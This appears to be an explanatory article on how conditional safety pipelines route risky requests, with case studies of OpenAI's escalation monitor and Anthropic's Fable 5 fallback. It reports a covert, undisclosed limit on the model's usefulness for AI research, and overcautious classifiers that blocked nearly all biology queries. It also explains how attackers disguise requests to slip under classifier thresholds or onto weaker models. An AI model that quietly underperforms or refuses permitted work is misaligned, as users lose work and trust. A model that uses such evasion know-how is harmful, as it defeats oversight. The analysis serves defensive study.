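# Attacks on the routing step of conditional safety pipelines

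## What is a conditional safety pipeline?

A conditional safety pipeline is an AI system in which the safeguards applied to a request depend on an earlier decision about that request. The routing step makes this decision by selecting a path, which consists of the model that will answer and any checks around it. Most of these systems use large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their routing steps range from small classifiers that look for dangerous topics to gates inside a single model. Some paths have weaker protection than others, so an adversary has a reason to attack the routing step rather than the strongest safeguard.

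A user pastes a blood test into a chatbot and asks why her iron is low. A small classifier first scores the message for its resemblance to hazardous biology. The score isn't zero, because talk of blood cells and proteins overlaps a little with laboratory research, but it falls below the operator's cut-off, so the main model answers. If the score had been slightly higher, in some systems a slower, more accurate classifier would have checked the message again and probably let it through. In others, a less capable model would have written the answer. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a notice from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists the interpretation of lab results among the everyday requests that an update should stop diverting so often.

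### Why operators check selectively

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training is not robust enough, which is why operators add separate monitors. A second language model that reads everything can double the cost of a service if it is about as capable as the model it monitors. Even fast screening models can be expensive at scale. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of screening for web attacks, puts the yearly cost of screening ten million requests a day at about $93,000 with one model and $614,000 with another.

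Checks also take time. This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out a task by issuing commands one after another. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a monitor on 10,007 such commands. A fast classifier alone took 4 milliseconds per command, and a version that passed suspicious commands to a second model took 520 milliseconds. Over a task of two hundred commands, the classifier alone would add less than a second, and the slower version would add nearly two minutes. The slower version flagged 1.73% of harmless commands, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. Both versions caught every malicious command, but all of these carried the same payload, so this is weak evidence about other attacks. OpenAI warns users that additional safety checks can take extra time, and offers them a faster, less capable model if they would rather not wait.

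Classifiers also produce false positives, which are harmless items they flag. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, and that both limited its use. At that rate, a service with ten million requests a day would refuse 38,000 of them.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

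This kind of classifier gives each request a score, and the system flags requests that score above a threshold the operator chooses. In this invented example, the classifier sorts 10,000 requests, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. The 495 harmless requests in the flagged row are false positives, and they make up 5% of harmless traffic. The ten harmful requests that scored below the threshold are false negatives.

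Precision is 15% largely because harmful requests are rare, not necessarily because the classifier is bad. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same recall and 5% false positive rate would produce more than 500 false alarms for every harmful request caught.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose it raises recall to 97% and doubles the false positives to 990. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged requests. If the pipeline refuses them, 990 harmless requests go unanswered. If it sends them to a second check instead, the operator runs that check on 1,087 requests out of 10,000, and most of the people who sent the 990 harmless ones never notice. Operators sometimes accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic sets a classifier to flag some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests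 the safety margin. It does this because dangerous and beneficial biology can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop.

### Four designs and their weaker paths

In an escalation design, a first-stage classifier checks all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate check. Cunningham and colleagues tested a pair in which the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated roughly a tenth of traffic. If a first-stage check takes one unit of compute, the pair averages $1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$ units per request, against 3 for running the accurate check on everything. Because a first-stage flag triggers the second check rather than a refusal, the operator can set the threshold low and use a fairly weak classifier.

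Kramár and colleagues make the first stage even cheaper by using an activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes as it processes text. Their pipeline passes a request if the probe's score is at or below $\tau_1$, treats it as harmful if the score is at or above $\tau_2$, and sends it to a language model for judgement if the score falls in between. On test data, this combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

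In an escalation design, the same model answers every request, but requests on the weaker path get less scrutiny. A request that scores low at the first stage never reaches the more accurate check. *Escalate or Close* reports that one screening model, working alone, escalated 99% of a family of web attacks that its designers had held out of training. With a simple first stage in front of it that looks only at short fragments of text and forwards a fifth of traffic, the system escalated 19% of those attacks. A better first stage raised this to 79%.

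A fallback design hands flagged requests to a less capable model. Anthropic adopted it for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, reasoning that an answer from a lesser model is a far better experience than a refusal. The less capable model can give a malicious user less help and, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* points out, it has strong safeguards of its own. The greater risk is a harmful request that goes unflagged, because it stays with the most capable model. The "weaker path" in a fallback design is therefore the default one, which has fewer restrictions and more of the abilities an attacker wants, so the attacker tries to avoid being rerouted.

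Saving money is the usual purpose of a model router, a component that chooses which of several complete models answers a request. *RouteLLM* (2024) introduced a widely studied version with two models, one strong and expensive, the other weak and cheap. The router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer to a query $q$, and compares it with a threshold $\alpha$:

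$$R_\alpha(q) = \begin{cases} \text{strong model} & \text{if } P(\text{strong beats weak} \mid q) \ge \alpha \\ \text{weak model} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Raising $\alpha$ sends more traffic to the cheap model. Commercial routers may weigh other factors too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists conversation type, complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent. Neither account mentions harmfulness. Such a router becomes part of a safety pipeline more or less by accident, because the models it routes to differ in how reliably they refuse.

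The weaker path is then a less safety-trained model. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 250 harmful prompts on the two models they were routing between. Most of the prompts already used known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The weak model, Mixtral-8x7B, gave harmful answers to 76% of them, and the strong one, GPT-4o, to 10.4%. The gap depends on which models the operator pairs, and a cheap model does not necessarily comply with harmful prompts. Still, an ordinary cost-saving router can send harmful prompts to the weaker model even when nobody is attacking it. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) found that the open-source routers they tested did this with most plainly harmful prompts.

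A safety router scores each available model for the harm it is likely to do on a given request and picks the one with the lowest score. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) found that this gave little benefit on their benchmarks when the test requests came from categories absent from training. In most cases the router served the model that had looked safest overall.

Routing steps also differ in the evidence they use. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routing, a single choice of model for each query, from cascading, in which a small model tries first and a larger one takes over if the answer looks inadequate. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a single-stage router as a function of the request $x$ alone. A cascade router at stage $t$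 also has the features $z_1, \dots, z_t$ that earlier stages produced, and it either stops or defers to the next stage. Stopping at stage $t$ incurs a total penalty of $\kappa_1 + \dots + \kappa_t$.

For security, the evidence a router uses probably matters more than its running cost. A single-stage router sees only $x$, all of which a malicious user writes. The attacker has less control over the model's output, so an exchange classifier judges that output together with the input that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues found that some harmful requests look harmless until the model starts to respond.

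The remaining design operates inside one model. A mixture-of-experts model has layers that contain many subnetworks, called experts, of which an internal gate activates a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). The attraction, as Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, explains, is that the model can grow while the computation per token stays bounded. Mixtral-8x7B uses two of eight experts in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128. *RouterInterp* (2026) gives the standard recipe. The gate multiplies the token's internal representation $x$ by a learned matrix, converts the results into a probability $g_i(x)$ for each expert $E_i$, and keeps the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the $k$ most probable. The layer's output is their weighted sum:

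$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Training normally shapes this gate to predict text well and to spread work across the experts, not to act as a safeguard. But if some experts contribute more to refusals than others, then some selections of experts are less safe because they make less use of the components that produce refusals. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that the selection can matter. Ordinary safety training improved such models, but the gains collapsed when the original routing was restored. Much of the improvement had come from routing around unsafe experts without repairing them. However, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) reports only modest differences in how Mixtral routes harmful and benign prompts, with most experts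 serving both.

### What an attacker wants, and what an attacker can see

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) treat the robustness of the component that orchestrates models as a separate safety problem. Besides attempts to get harmful content, Zhang and colleagues count attacks on this component that raise the operator's costs by sending easy questions to the expensive model, and attacks that degrade other people's answers by sending hard questions to the cheap one. When safety is at stake, the attacker tries to change the route of a harmful request while keeping the request useful.

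The usefulness condition limits attackers, because a request distorted enough to evade the classifier does them little good if the model can't work with it either. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss in performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 32.3% under one disguising attack and 49% under another. Both drops are large, but the difference between them suggests, as they warn, that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

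Research on these attacks assumes one of three levels of access. With full access, the attacker has the router's weights and can compute how each change to a request would affect the router's score. This is realistic when the router's code and weights are public, and is a worst case otherwise. With query-only access, the attacker can send requests and observe the results, which vary widely in how much they reveal. In the intermediate setting of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker sees the router's numerical scores, which is a generous assumption. A user of Anthropic's fallback system sees only a notice when the model has switched, which amounts to a yes or no. With no access, the attacker knows nothing about the particular router and has to prepare a request from general expectations about how routers behave.

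A success rate from one level is a poor guide to another. Bhatti and Vaddina define four adversaries, none of whom can observe weights or activations, and hold that a result against one does not transfer to the rest. One of the four can push a share of requests onto a cheaper branch. The other three act only after the router has chosen a model, by planting instructions in material that the model retrieves. The strongest realistic one of these three has to know which model is answering.

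Changing the route is usually not enough for an attack to succeed, because the model that receives the request may still refuse it. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, even the weak model withheld a harmful answer about a quarter of the time. Likewise, a jailbreak that works on the main model achieves nothing if a classifier diverts the request first. A complete attack therefore tends to need a single request that gets past the routing step, overcomes the refusals of whichever model receives it, and remains clear enough to produce a useful answer. The exception is a path whose model barely refuses. Kassem and colleagues used Mistral-7B as their weak model, and it failed under every attack they tried, so the defence depended almost entirely on routing harmful requests elsewhere. In mixture-of-experts models, routing and refusal are harder to separate because the gate is part of the same network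 that produces the refusal. An attacker who shifts the choice of experts may also be weakening the refusal.

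## How do OpenAI and Anthropic route risky requests?

OpenAI uses an escalation design to screen conversations for biological and cyber risk, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a fallback design. Both companies have published enough detail to trace a request through each system and see who is affected by routing errors.

### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The High level applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could do this, but applied the level as a precaution. The High level calls for extra safeguards, including a two-tier monitor.

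The first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether content concerns biology, not whether it is dangerous. Only biology content goes on to the second tier, a reasoning model that classifies the response within a taxonomy of biological threats to determine whether the user may see it. The main categories are weaponization, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use, where "dual use" describes knowledge that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Practical help with modifying or growing a self-replicating agent counts as high-risk even if the goal is a vaccine, while general explanations count as low-risk. A student's question about how vaccines work should therefore reach the second tier and still be answered.

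In each turn of a conversation, this monitor scans the user's messages, the model's calls to external tools and the final output, so a conversation that begins innocuously can still reach the second tier if the answer is about biology. The monitor covers all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version. OpenAI does not list the faster model that answers most ChatGPT questions as covered, so GPT-5's model router probably affects whether the monitor runs.

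OpenAI published separate scores for the two tiers:

| Tier | What it has to distinguish | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology from other conversations | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor, on challenging prompts | Weaponization and seriously helpful dual-use content from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

At these rates, the first tier misses 40 of every 1,000 biology conversations, and about a quarter of the conversations it flags have nothing to do with biology. Each false flag adds only an extra check and a short delay. Mistakes at the second tier are more serious. It let through 162 of every 1,000 dangerous test items, and 35% of the items it flagged did not belong in the restricted categories. In use, the system would withhold those legitimate answers from the user. OpenAI favoured recall over precision at both tiers and warns that the system will sometimes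 block safe uses.

The second row probably understates the monitor's performance on ordinary traffic, because OpenAI built the test from jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and from borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The first row gives the share of all biology conversations that the classifier recognizes, which may overstate or understate the share of dangerous ones it recognizes. Dangerous conversations could be easier to recognize than average if they use plain technical language, or harder if someone has disguised them. Multiplying the two recall figures therefore doesn't give the recall of the whole monitor.

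Both rows also come from earlier tests for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI did not repeat the tests for GPT-5 because it was reusing the same classifiers. This seems reasonable for scanning user messages, but less so for scanning outputs, because a new model may write differently.

OpenAI described the monitor as judging one conversation at a time. It also identified a related risk that a user might gather individually harmless pieces of information over several sessions and combine them into something dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI considered this risk low because novices in its own test had gained no significant help.

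### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, described the safety approach as largely unchanged. Bigger changes came in 2026 as the models became better at hacking. In February, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. In September, it released GPT-6 Astra, the first to reach the top level, "Critical". With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

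OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers, applied to cybersecurity as well as to biology and chemistry. The first tier now contains updated versions of the older topical classifiers and also activation probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers. A flag from any classifier in this tier is enough to escalate the content.

Adding a classifier in this way cannot increase the number of misses, but how much it reduces them depends on how much the classifiers' errors overlap. Suppose classifiers $A$ and $B$ miss shares $m_A$ and $m_B$ of relevant conversations. If their errors are independent, the pair misses a share $m_A \times m_B$, which is 0.16% when each misses 4%. If both miss exactly the same conversations, the pair still misses 4%. Reading activations as well as text could plausibly reduce the overlap, but an attacker who looks for requests that fool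 both classifiers will find whatever overlap remains. OpenAI evidently has this problem in mind, since it trains the model's own refusals in biology separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them.

The classifiers' false positives also add up. If each flags 5% of harmless traffic, the two together may flag as much as 10%, so the second tier has more to check.

Activation probes also let the system step in earlier, because OpenAI runs them while the model is writing in higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether to block it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company added these probes with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune new probes for each one and can't simply carry over old test scores, as it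 did from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5. For Astra, OpenAI evaluated the two tiers end to end, which reflects the protection users actually get better than a separate score for each tier.

#### Routing by account

The GPT-5 monitor chose a path based on content, and by the time of Astra, the account mattered too. OpenAI now includes in its threat model users who split a harmful project into permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products, a kind of risk it had considered low a year earlier. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, it has given its monitors more context so that they can detect such patterns.

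OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for these accounts. Under this boundary, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests that the standard policy allows. Accounts that cross defined risk thresholds may also face tighter blocking, lose access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or be banned. An attacker who finds the right wording for one message could therefore still fail because of the account's earlier messages. Opening a new account might let the attacker escape that history, so the protection depends partly on how well OpenAI links accounts to people.

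OpenAI gives vetted security professionals more access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates that a flaw is real) without Daybreak Blue, and 92% with it. Of the routing decisions OpenAI describes, this one has the largest measured effect, and it depends more on a person's credentials than on the wording of a request. A stolen trusted account could therefore be more useful to an attacker than a clever jailbreak. OpenAI includes compromised identities in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security.

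#### An outside test of GPT-6.2

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. It has the same Critical rating for cybersecurity and a High rating for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Before release, the nonprofit SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks, tested several variants of the model, some with OpenAI's full production safeguards and one with the biology classifiers turned off.

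SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness that tests of the full system would have missed. One benchmark consists of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Every variant with production safeguards refused these requests throughout the assessment, but an early variant without the classifiers rarely refused them. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused on their own. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

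For this task, the early variant depended almost entirely on the classifiers. If they had missed a request, the model would probably have complied. OpenAI fixed the problem before release, but the case shows that a system can pass every test from the outside even when one of its layers has largely stopped working.

### Claude Fable 5's fallback and its safety margin

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on June 9, 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that check user requests and the model's responses for dangerous cybersecurity and biology work. The system notifies users when it falls back to another model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in June and Opus 5 by August.

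Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, in addition to its visible restrictions. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it reversed the policy within about a day of the launch. Visible notices help attackers by showing which attempts the classifier caught. But without them, legitimate users can't tell a restricted answer from the model's best effort, and the reaction in June suggests that they resent this.

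The classifiers' most unusual feature is the size of their safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places cybersecurity requests on a scale from clearly benign through ambiguous to clearly harmful. A request to find security vulnerabilities, for example, can be ambiguous because both defenders and attackers look for them. A classifier that never made mistakes could start blocking where the ambiguous requests begin. With the safety margin, the classifiers start blocking earlier, among the benign requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

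A simplified model shows what this buys. Let a harmful request have a score of $h$, and let a disguise lower the score by $\delta$. A classifier with threshold $\tau$ still flags the disguised request as long as

$$h - \delta \ge \tau,$$

so the attacker needs a disguise that lowers the score by more than $h - \tau$. If $h$ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7, a reduction of just over 0.2 will do. If the operator moves the threshold down to 0.4, the attacker needs a reduction of more than 0.5, and a disguise that strong may also confuse the model. In exchange, the classifier now flags every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

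In the model, disguises lower a score gradually. Anthropic makes a similar assumption when it argues that many jailbreaks are minor because they get a request past the classifier only for tasks inside the margin, where little harm is possible. But a disguise that makes a request look like it belongs to another subject could cross even a wide margin in one step. Anthropic accepts that narrow but harmful jailbreaks are likely to appear. At the end of June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one technique that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

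For cybersecurity, Anthropic set a much larger margin than in any earlier launch. For biology it went further and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its own assessments had found that the model could give a malicious actor significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined a narrower filter. The decision benefited people who wanted Fable 5 for other purposes but disadvantaged biologists.

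### The suspension of June 2026

Within days of the launch, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On June 12, three days after the release, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order immediately barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from accessing the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that the order also caused trouble inside the company, where many foreign-born employees need to use the models.

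Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

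#### Did the bypass expose anything dangerous?

Anthropic argues that the bypass did not give access to any capability unique to its new models. When it ran the same problems on weaker models, many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. In the company's view, the researchers had reached a borderline task inside the safety margin, and the task was routine defensive work.

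This is good evidence that anyone looking for the particular vulnerabilities in the report could have found them with another model. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might also work on harder problems that only Fable 5 can solve. Ruling that out would require trying the technique on tasks that weaker models can't do. Anthropic classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, but it is judging its own product.

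Outside assessments differ, and none is fully independent. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report warranted. She had read the report, which Anthropic gave her. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their finding is notable because the government had imposed the controls, but the public account of it comes from Anthropic.

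David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a less favourable account, saying that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted (Tom's Hardware, cited in the blog post *Fable 5 is back*, 2026). Anthropic says it moved quickly to address the bypass. The two accounts may be compatible. Anthropic officials were telling the administration at the time that the report revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, so the company may have seen little reason to hurry.

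Part of the dispute is over what counts as a failure. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block this sort of task, and they didn't block it, so the routing step made an error by the company's own standard. But on the published evidence, the error probably didn't put anyone in danger. A wide safety margin makes this kind of disagreement likely because it forbids many harmless tasks, and a researcher who gets any of them past the classifiers can report a successful bypass.

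The episode also shows a limit of fallback. The new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, a user who triggers the classifier might still learn what the Amazon researchers learned. Fallback withholds only the abilities that the second model lacks, so for tasks both models can do, the main protection is the second model's safeguards.

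### The cost to legitimate users

At launch, Anthropic described the safeguards as stricter than ideal, predicted that they would frustrate some users, and promised to reduce false positives over time. Developers did object. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards. He isn't neutral, since his business benefits when customers spread their work over several models, but he would also be among the first to notice such a shift.

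Anthropic made the first large correction on August 7. It trains its classifiers using what it calls a constitution, a set of rules that separates allowed content from restricted content. For the update, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

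For every 100 fallbacks before the change, there would now be about 15. The percentage doesn't measure how common fallbacks were originally. Determining whether the classifier became more accurate or merely more lenient would also require its recall on harmful requests before and after the change. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. Because the launch filter had blocked nearly the whole subject, much of the reduction could plausibly have come from clearly harmless questions, such as those about symptoms or schoolwork.

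Professional biologists benefited much less because Fable 5 still rerouted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that this left the model unusable for professional research and drug development. It addresses this with a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

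By September, some cybersecurity users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting out conservative and would improve. The August and September changes support this, though the classifier Anthropic added in between had made matters worse for programmers.

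OpenAI's users face similar problems, though less visibly. SecureBio tested Astra, with its safeguards in place, on a benchmark of harmful and benign biology requests, and OpenAI published the results. The system refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. It thus let through about half as many harmful requests as the older system but refused nearly five times as many benign ones. Before the release, OpenAI had warned that the new safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt work that did not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

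### How the two designs fail

The same mistake has different consequences in the two systems:

| | OpenAI's escalation | Anthropic's fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The first classifier flags a harmless request | A reasoning model checks it, and the user gets the normal answer unless that model errs too | A less capable model answers |
| The first classifier flags a harmful request | The reasoning model blocks the answer if it recognizes the harm | A less capable model answers or refuses |
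| The first classifier misses a harmful request | The main model answers or refuses | The most capable public model answers or refuses |

False alarms are less of a problem for OpenAI because a second check releases the harmless requests, which lets it keep a broad first filter. When Fable 5 launched, its biology classifier was almost a topic filter, with nearly the same boundary as the first tier of OpenAI's monitor. But Anthropic had no second check between the flag and the fallback, so every false alarm moved a user to a weaker model, and Anthropic came under pressure to narrow the filter. A narrower filter has a boundary closer to the content it is supposed to stop, which leaves less room for error. A second check before the fallback might ease this pressure, and Anthropic has studied two-stage designs in its work on Constitutional Classifiers++.

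Under escalation, the second tier can overrule a correct flag. The GPT-5 monitor's reasoning model missed about 16% of dangerous items on its hard test set, and each miss would let an answer reach the user even though the first tier had correctly flagged the request. Under fallback, no second classifier can clear a flagged request, but the harmful request still reaches a working model. That model also gets better over time. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 within two months. Fallback is safe only as long as the fallback model stays below the capability level that made the classifier necessary, or refuses harmful requests well enough by itself.

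In both designs, if the first classifier misses a harmful request, the conversation continues as normal, and only the model's training and any later scan of its output can stop a harmful answer. OpenAI and Anthropic also look for misuse afterward, which can lead to a ban, but by then the user has already received the answer.

Missed requests are also much harder for outsiders to count. A programmer whose session drops to a weaker model sees a notice and can complain, and enough complaints lead to figures like Anthropic's 85%, but someone who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to report it. Most public evidence about these systems therefore concerns false positives, and evidence about misses comes mostly from people who look for them, as the Amazon researchers did.

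## How much protection is lost when the first stage misses?

When the first-stage classifier in an escalation design misses a harmful request, the second check never runs, so its accuracy makes no difference to that request. The resulting loss of protection can be calculated with basic probability.

### The recall cap

Let $r_1$ be the first stage's recall, which is the share of harmful requests it escalates. Let $r_2$ be the share of those escalated harmful requests that the second stage flags. The pipeline catches a harmful request only if both stages flag it, so its overall recall is

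$$R = r_1 \times r_2.$$

This product is exact, even if the two stages' errors are correlated, because $r_2$ is measured only on requests that the first stage passed on. If an operator measures the second stage on a different set of harmful requests, the product becomes an estimate. Since $r_2$ can't exceed 1, $R$ can't exceed $r_1$.

OpenAI's scores for the GPT-5 monitor, 0.960 and 0.838, give a sense of scale. They come from different test sets, so the result is only an illustration. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the topical classifier would escalate 960 and the reasoning monitor would catch about 804. Now suppose an adversary finds a way of writing requests that cuts first-stage recall to 0.5:

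| First-stage recall | Escalated | Caught at second-stage recall 0.838 | Caught by a perfect second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 960 | 804 | 960 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 419 | 500 |

Without the attack, the second stage is the weaker one, and making it perfect would catch 156 more requests. Under attack, making it perfect would catch only 81 more, and 500 would still get through. *Escalate or Close* reports this kind of loss for a web-attack screener placed behind a simple first stage.

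OpenAI calls its monitor a form of defence in depth and argues that an attacker would have to get past the model's refusals and all layers of system protection. The monitor's two tiers add less protection than this suggests, because anything the first tier misses never reaches the second. However, the monitor scans each conversation at several points, so $r_1$ should be the probability that at least one scan triggers escalation. The cap also applies only to the monitor, and the model itself may still refuse.

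### Why cascades are attractive anyway

For harmless requests, the same multiplication works in the operator's favour. If the first stage escalates a share $f_1$ of harmless requests, and the second stage flags a share $f_2$ of those, the pipeline's false positive rate is

$$F = f_1 \times f_2.$$

With a lower threshold, the invented classifier from earlier flags 97 of 100 harmful requests and 990 of 9,900 harmless ones. If the second stage flags 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, the pipeline catches 92 harmful requests and refuses about 20 harmless ones. If the first stage refused everything it flagged, it would catch five more harmful requests and refuse 970 more harmless ones.

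This works because numbers close to 1 stay fairly close to 1 when multiplied, while small numbers shrink fast. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, used this effect to find faces in photographs. Their detector examines a huge number of small windows in each image, almost none of which contain a face. The first classifier makes two simple brightness comparisons. They lowered its threshold until it detected every face in a validation set, and at that threshold it also passed 40% of the windows without faces. The windows that pass go on to more complex classifiers, and the full cascade has 38 stages.

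Their longer account, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), works through a ten-stage example in which each stage detects 99% of faces and lets through 30% of everything else:

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90, \qquad 0.30^{10} \approx 0.000006.$$

The face-detection cascade keeps 90% of faces and passes about six in a million image windows that contain no face. In an experiment, a ten-stage cascade was about as accurate as one large classifier and nearly ten times faster.

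Viola and Jones knew about this cap, and called the false negative rate the key measure of an early filter. In a companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, they point out that machine learning algorithms are usually designed for low overall error, not for the extremely high detection rates a cascade needs. Today's safety classifiers seem to have the same mismatch. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested models that screen for unsafe content and found that their precision was consistently well above their recall, although a first stage needs recall more than precision.

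Comparison with the face detector makes a safety pipeline look better than it is, for two reasons. Faces don't change their appearance to avoid detection, so recall on a validation set was a reasonable guide to recall in use. Also, the harmless items that reach a later stage are the ones that most resemble the target, so later classifiers have higher false positive rates at a given detection rate, as *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* notes. An operator who measures $f_2$ on ordinary traffic will therefore probably underestimate it.

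### Buying recall with computation

The operator can raise $r_1$ by lowering the first threshold, and the drawback is mostly extra computation. In the invented example, the two-stage pipeline then catches about seven more harmful requests and refuses only about ten more harmless ones. It also runs 502 more second-stage checks, or roughly 75 for each additional harmful request caught.

Each further reduction tends to cost more, because the harmful requests still below the threshold are the ones that look most innocent to the classifier. There is also a point at which the first stage stops paying for itself. If the checks cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per request and the first stage escalates a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost is $c_1 + e c_2$. This is less than the cost of running the second check on everything only while

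$$e < 1 - \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues tested a pair in which $c_1$ is about a third of $c_2$, so the break-even point is about two-thirds of traffic. Beyond that, dropping the first stage and running the accurate check on every request saves compute and removes the cap. With an activation probe that uses almost no compute, the break-even point is close to 100%, so keeping the first stage almost always saves compute, but the cap remains.

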